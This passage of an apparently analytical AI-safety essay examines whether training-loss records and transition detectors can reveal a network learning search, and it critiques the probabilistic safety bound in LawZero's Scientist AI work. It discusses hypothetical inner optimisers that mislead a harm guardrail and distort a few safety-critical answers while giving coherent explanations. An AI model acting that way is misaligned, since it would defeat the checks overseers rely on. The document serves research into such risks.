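- Text contains planning problems of every difficulty, from choosing the next word of a rhyme to winning a chess game. This mixture could provide partial credit and make gradual formation more likely.

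In an intermediate experiment, researchers could mix path-finding problems into a language model's training text, at 10% of tokens in one run, 1% in the next and 0.1% in another, to find the share at which the detector no longer detects that the model has learned to search. They could then repeat this with larger models. The results would still concern a planted skill, but they would show how quickly the detector's sensitivity falls as search becomes a smaller part of what a network does.

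### What smoothness excludes

A smooth record can rule out a large, fast change in the measured quantity, at the resolution of the measurements. Suppose a developer records the test loss every 1,000 steps with a random error of 0.01, and compares the average of the ten measurements before each point with the average of the ten after it. A lasting drop of 0.013 between two checkpoints would be about three times the standard error of that comparison, so a record without such a drop is good evidence that no larger one occurred.

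This would not catch the planning procedure in the earlier example, which halved the loss on one token in 10,000. If the average loss is 3, halving the loss on those tokens lowers the average by 0.00015, nearly 90 times less than the smallest drop the developer could detect. The record would look smooth even if the network learned to plan within a single training step.

At least four other possibilities are compatible with a smooth record:

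- The network assembled search slowly, with each part lowering the loss a little. Probes for predicted outcomes or future actions might reveal this, if researchers repeated them at many checkpoints.
- Search formed through many small jumps that blurred together in the average. Separating the loss by example might reveal some of them.
- The network could already search at the first checkpoint. This is a particular problem for records of fine-tuning, which begin with a network that has already had most of its training. Only an examination of the starting network would help.
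- The network already searched, for instance to predict what people would do, and training changed what its evaluation step favours. Detecting this requires a measurement of the objective, and nobody has a reliable one for large models.

An alarm does not prove that search has formed either. In the imagined 1,000 runs, the detector raises 84 alarms because of search and, with a false-alarm rate of only 10%, another 80 false ones. The probability of search after an alarm is therefore about 51%. If unrelated changes raised an alarm in 90% of runs, whether or not search formed, an alarm would raise the probability of search only from 20% to about 21%.

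Researchers have seen abrupt changes when networks learned modular addition, parity and grammar, none of which requires search. Showing that a transition produced search therefore takes internal evidence like that for the Sokoban agent. Even without that evidence, detecting a transition and tracing it to particular weights would still show researchers when and where to use their other tools, which is a modest aim included in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*.

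### Whether gradual change is easier to watch

If search forms gradually, developers might not need an alarm. In a comment on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, John Wentworth argues that a network changes slowly and continuously between transitions, so observers can see what is happening and extrapolate its behaviour, which makes safety problems much easier. Extrapolation fails at transitions, so he thinks they matter most to detect. He calls this version of the argument hand-wavy.

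The argument works if someone is measuring the right quantity. In the earlier example, the network's plans need 20 successful steps, and its reliability per step rises from 80% to 100% over 20,000 training steps, with no abrupt change. Halfway through training, a researcher who tracks reliability per step has seen it rise steadily from 80% to 90%, and correctly predicts 100% at the end. A researcher who tracks the share of plans completed has seen it rise from 1% to 12%. Extending that line predicts 23% at the end of training, when the network will in fact complete every plan, so this researcher gets no useful warning.

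In the same discussion, Mikhail Samin raised a similar concern about grokking. He speculated that a network may slowly build an algorithm that has little influence on the output until it is accurate enough for further improvements to matter. Anyone who notices only the jump in performance would then miss most of the process. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the agenda, found this reasonable and called training and test performance "lagging indicators" of a transition. In his group's limited experience, transitions showed up earlier in the learning coefficient, but he didn't know whether this kind would show up early enough. He also guessed that researchers could learn what they need about a structure at the transition, without following each step of its construction.

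Samin's concern applies even more to gradual search. A network that builds search slowly but starts relying on it suddenly at least produces a late signal, while one whose reliance also grows slowly may produce none unless researchers already track the relevant part of the network. Gradual formation gives developers more time to notice the search, but they can use that time only if they have fairly specific measurements.

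In her later review of the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy questions whether transitions should be its central subject. She thinks singular learning theory could help explain how networks generalise, whether or not they learn in phases, and that explaining generalisation matters more for alignment. Such an explanation would be directly relevant to a network whose objective agrees with the intended one on the training data but differs elsewhere, which is the case where a smooth trajectory is least informative.

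### The Scientist AI safety argument

Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing the Scientist AI around a predictor that it intends to have no goals. As Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI*, training begins with a random network, which almost certainly has no persistent goal, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices. The target is an ideal predictor that has no goals either, but they note that the network could acquire goals during training.

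Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to put a limit on this risk. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the work, calls it a formal safety case. The system works as follows:

1. The predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns a probability that the statement is true. Training pushes these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset.
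2. Training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects.
3. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

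A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm, under the ideal posterior, by more than a set limit. Such a predictor has to underestimate harm where the guardrail relies on its estimates.

To limit the chance of ending up with one, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. In each band, some share of the predictors is dangerous under the distribution from which training draws its starting network. Let R be the largest such share in any band. Training may favour dangerous predictors within a band, a process they call enrichment. Let C be the most by which it multiplies their share. Then, at any given training step,

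probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because the dangerous share never exceeds C × R in any band, so the average over the bands cannot exceed it either, even if training moves runs between bands. For example, if the dangerous shares in three bands are one, two and four in a billion, and training multiplies them by at most 1,000, the probability is at most four in a million. If training could multiply them by a billion, the limit would be 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem requires only that C be finite, so its practical value depends entirely on the arguments that C and R are small.

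### Coordination between errors

The argument that R is small also relies on coordination, but between harmful errors in the predictor's outputs rather than between the internal parts of a mechanism. Bengio and colleagues describe a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

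In the coordination argument for abrupt search, the loss eventually falls because training rewards the parts once they work together. Training never rewards a pattern of harmful errors, even a complete one, because it makes the predictions less accurate. The argument therefore doesn't predict that dangerous predictors form abruptly. The bound applies at every training step, whether the network changed abruptly or gradually, so it doesn't depend on a smooth record, and a transition would not refute it.

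The weakest part of the chatbot example is its assumption that errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues say the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because R is the actual share of dangerous predictors, whatever causes their errors. But a single internal cause could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a million contained a search procedure that favoured the harm and could recognise when to mislead the guardrail, R would be at least one in a million.

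Search might be common among accurate predictors. Suppose that searching predictors and rule-based ones reached the same loss, but the searching ones had a learning coefficient lower by 10. By the volume formula behind that coefficient, the searching predictors would occupy about 10^20 times as much of weight space at ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. Most would presumably search for accurate predictions, which is harmless. But making such a predictor dangerous could take far fewer than 10,000 small changes to its evaluation step.

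Bengio and colleagues consider this objection. They reply that even an inner optimiser has to produce a structured pattern of errors to cause harm, that this pattern is rare among predictors with similar loss, and that training has no direct reason to favour it. The point about training is stronger than the point about rarity, because the design doesn't reward harm, but nobody has counted how many low-loss networks contain a mechanism that could produce the errors together. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors. The later paper treats the corresponding claim about dangerous predictors as a conjecture that nobody has formally established for specific scenarios.

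### What the bound depends on

An appendix to the paper replaces the product C × R with a more detailed limit for each loss band. The probability that a predictor in the band is dangerous is at most

exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ).

| Term | Meaning | What would weaken the bound |
|---|---|---|
| dΨ | How rare harmful patterns are among predictors with similar loss, where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which these predictors can differ | Harmful errors that barely affect the loss |
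| log N | The logarithm of the number of error patterns that could produce the harm | Many different routes to the same harm |
| K₀ | How much the random starting distribution favours harmful patterns, compared with a neutral reference | Starting weights that lead to low estimates of harm |
| K | How much training can pick out dangerous predictors through features such as gradients and curvature | A feature that happens to identify dangerous predictors |

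The hope is that dΨ is enormous and the other terms are much smaller. In the simplest case in the appendix, predictors with similar loss differ from the posterior equally in every direction. Suppose there are 1,000 directions and ten are relevant to the harm. On average, those ten contain 1% of a predictor's total squared deviation. If a dangerous predictor needs half of its deviation in those ten directions, the appendix's formula puts the dangerous share below 10^(−350). If it needs only 2%, the formula gives a limit of 14%, which the other terms weaken further. The result therefore depends on how concentrated the harmful errors must be, not only on the number of directions.

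Real loss landscapes are also steeper in some directions than others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dΨ can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions, in which a predictor can change a lot without affecting the loss. They require training to give meaningful weight to questions about harm, so that errors on those questions raise the loss. But the total loss is an average, so a few crucial errors may still raise it very little.

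The argument also requires that the prior and the dataset not steer the posterior towards harm, and that the posterior itself be safe behind the guardrail over the whole deployment. Making each answer safe doesn't guarantee this, because many small, acceptable increases in risk could add up. The argument doesn't cover harm from misuse or from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also leaves out agents built on top of the predictor and interactions between several predictors.

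The system's explanations could provide some protection. A component called the Explainer generates statements that might account for the evidence, and the predictor assigns them probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect these explanations to reveal hidden agents, to the extent that the predictor can express its knowledge in words. They concede that the network could also encode beliefs that never reach the Explainer, and that an inner optimiser in the weights might produce coherent explanations while distorting a few safety-critical answers. In that case, the argument relies on coordinated errors being rare.

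A reader who doubts that C is small can still use a weaker result in the paper, which doesn't need any limit on enrichment. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor becomes safe too. But this result gives no assurance about the imperfect predictors that training passes through first, and developers will always deploy one of those because every real training run stops early.

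### Whether training records could test enrichment

Training records could help test the claim that C is small. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar loss and checking whether gradients, curvature or the state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) predict which ones are dangerous. Developers can record all three at each checkpoint.

Dangerous predictors should be too rare to study this way, so researchers would need a substitute, such as a harmless but coordinated pattern of underestimates on a chosen set of questions. Suppose 2% of predictors in a loss band show the pattern, but 10% of those with unusually high curvature do. Knowing that a predictor has high curvature then makes the pattern five times as likely, which adds about 1.6 to K. That would matter little if dΨ were in the hundreds. Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow with the number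 of errors the harm requires, not with the much larger number of ways predictors can differ. A feature that identified the pattern almost perfectly would be evidence against this expectation, although a harmless pattern may not behave like a harmful one.

Measuring enrichment is harder, because C compares the dangerous share after training with the share among untrained predictors of the same loss. Checkpoints provide only the share after training. Researchers can't measure the untrained share by drawing random networks, because almost none have a loss as low as a trained network's. Bengio and colleagues point to sampling methods from statistical physics that might reach the low-loss bands. They also propose searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because researchers may have searched in the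 wrong places.

Whether a record is smooth has almost no bearing on this test. If enrichment doubled every 5,000 steps, it would grow more than a millionfold in 100,000 steps without a jump. And a sudden improvement in grammar could leave the dangerous share unchanged.

The bound also concerns a distribution over training runs, and any one run is a single draw from it. It limits the probability of a dangerous predictor at each step separately, so the probability that a run has one at some step could be higher. By the same arithmetic as for the positive controls, if 59 independent runs all ended without a dangerous predictor, we could conclude at 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of runs end with one. Supporting a limit of one in a million by testing alone would take about three million runs and a test that never missed a dangerous predictor.
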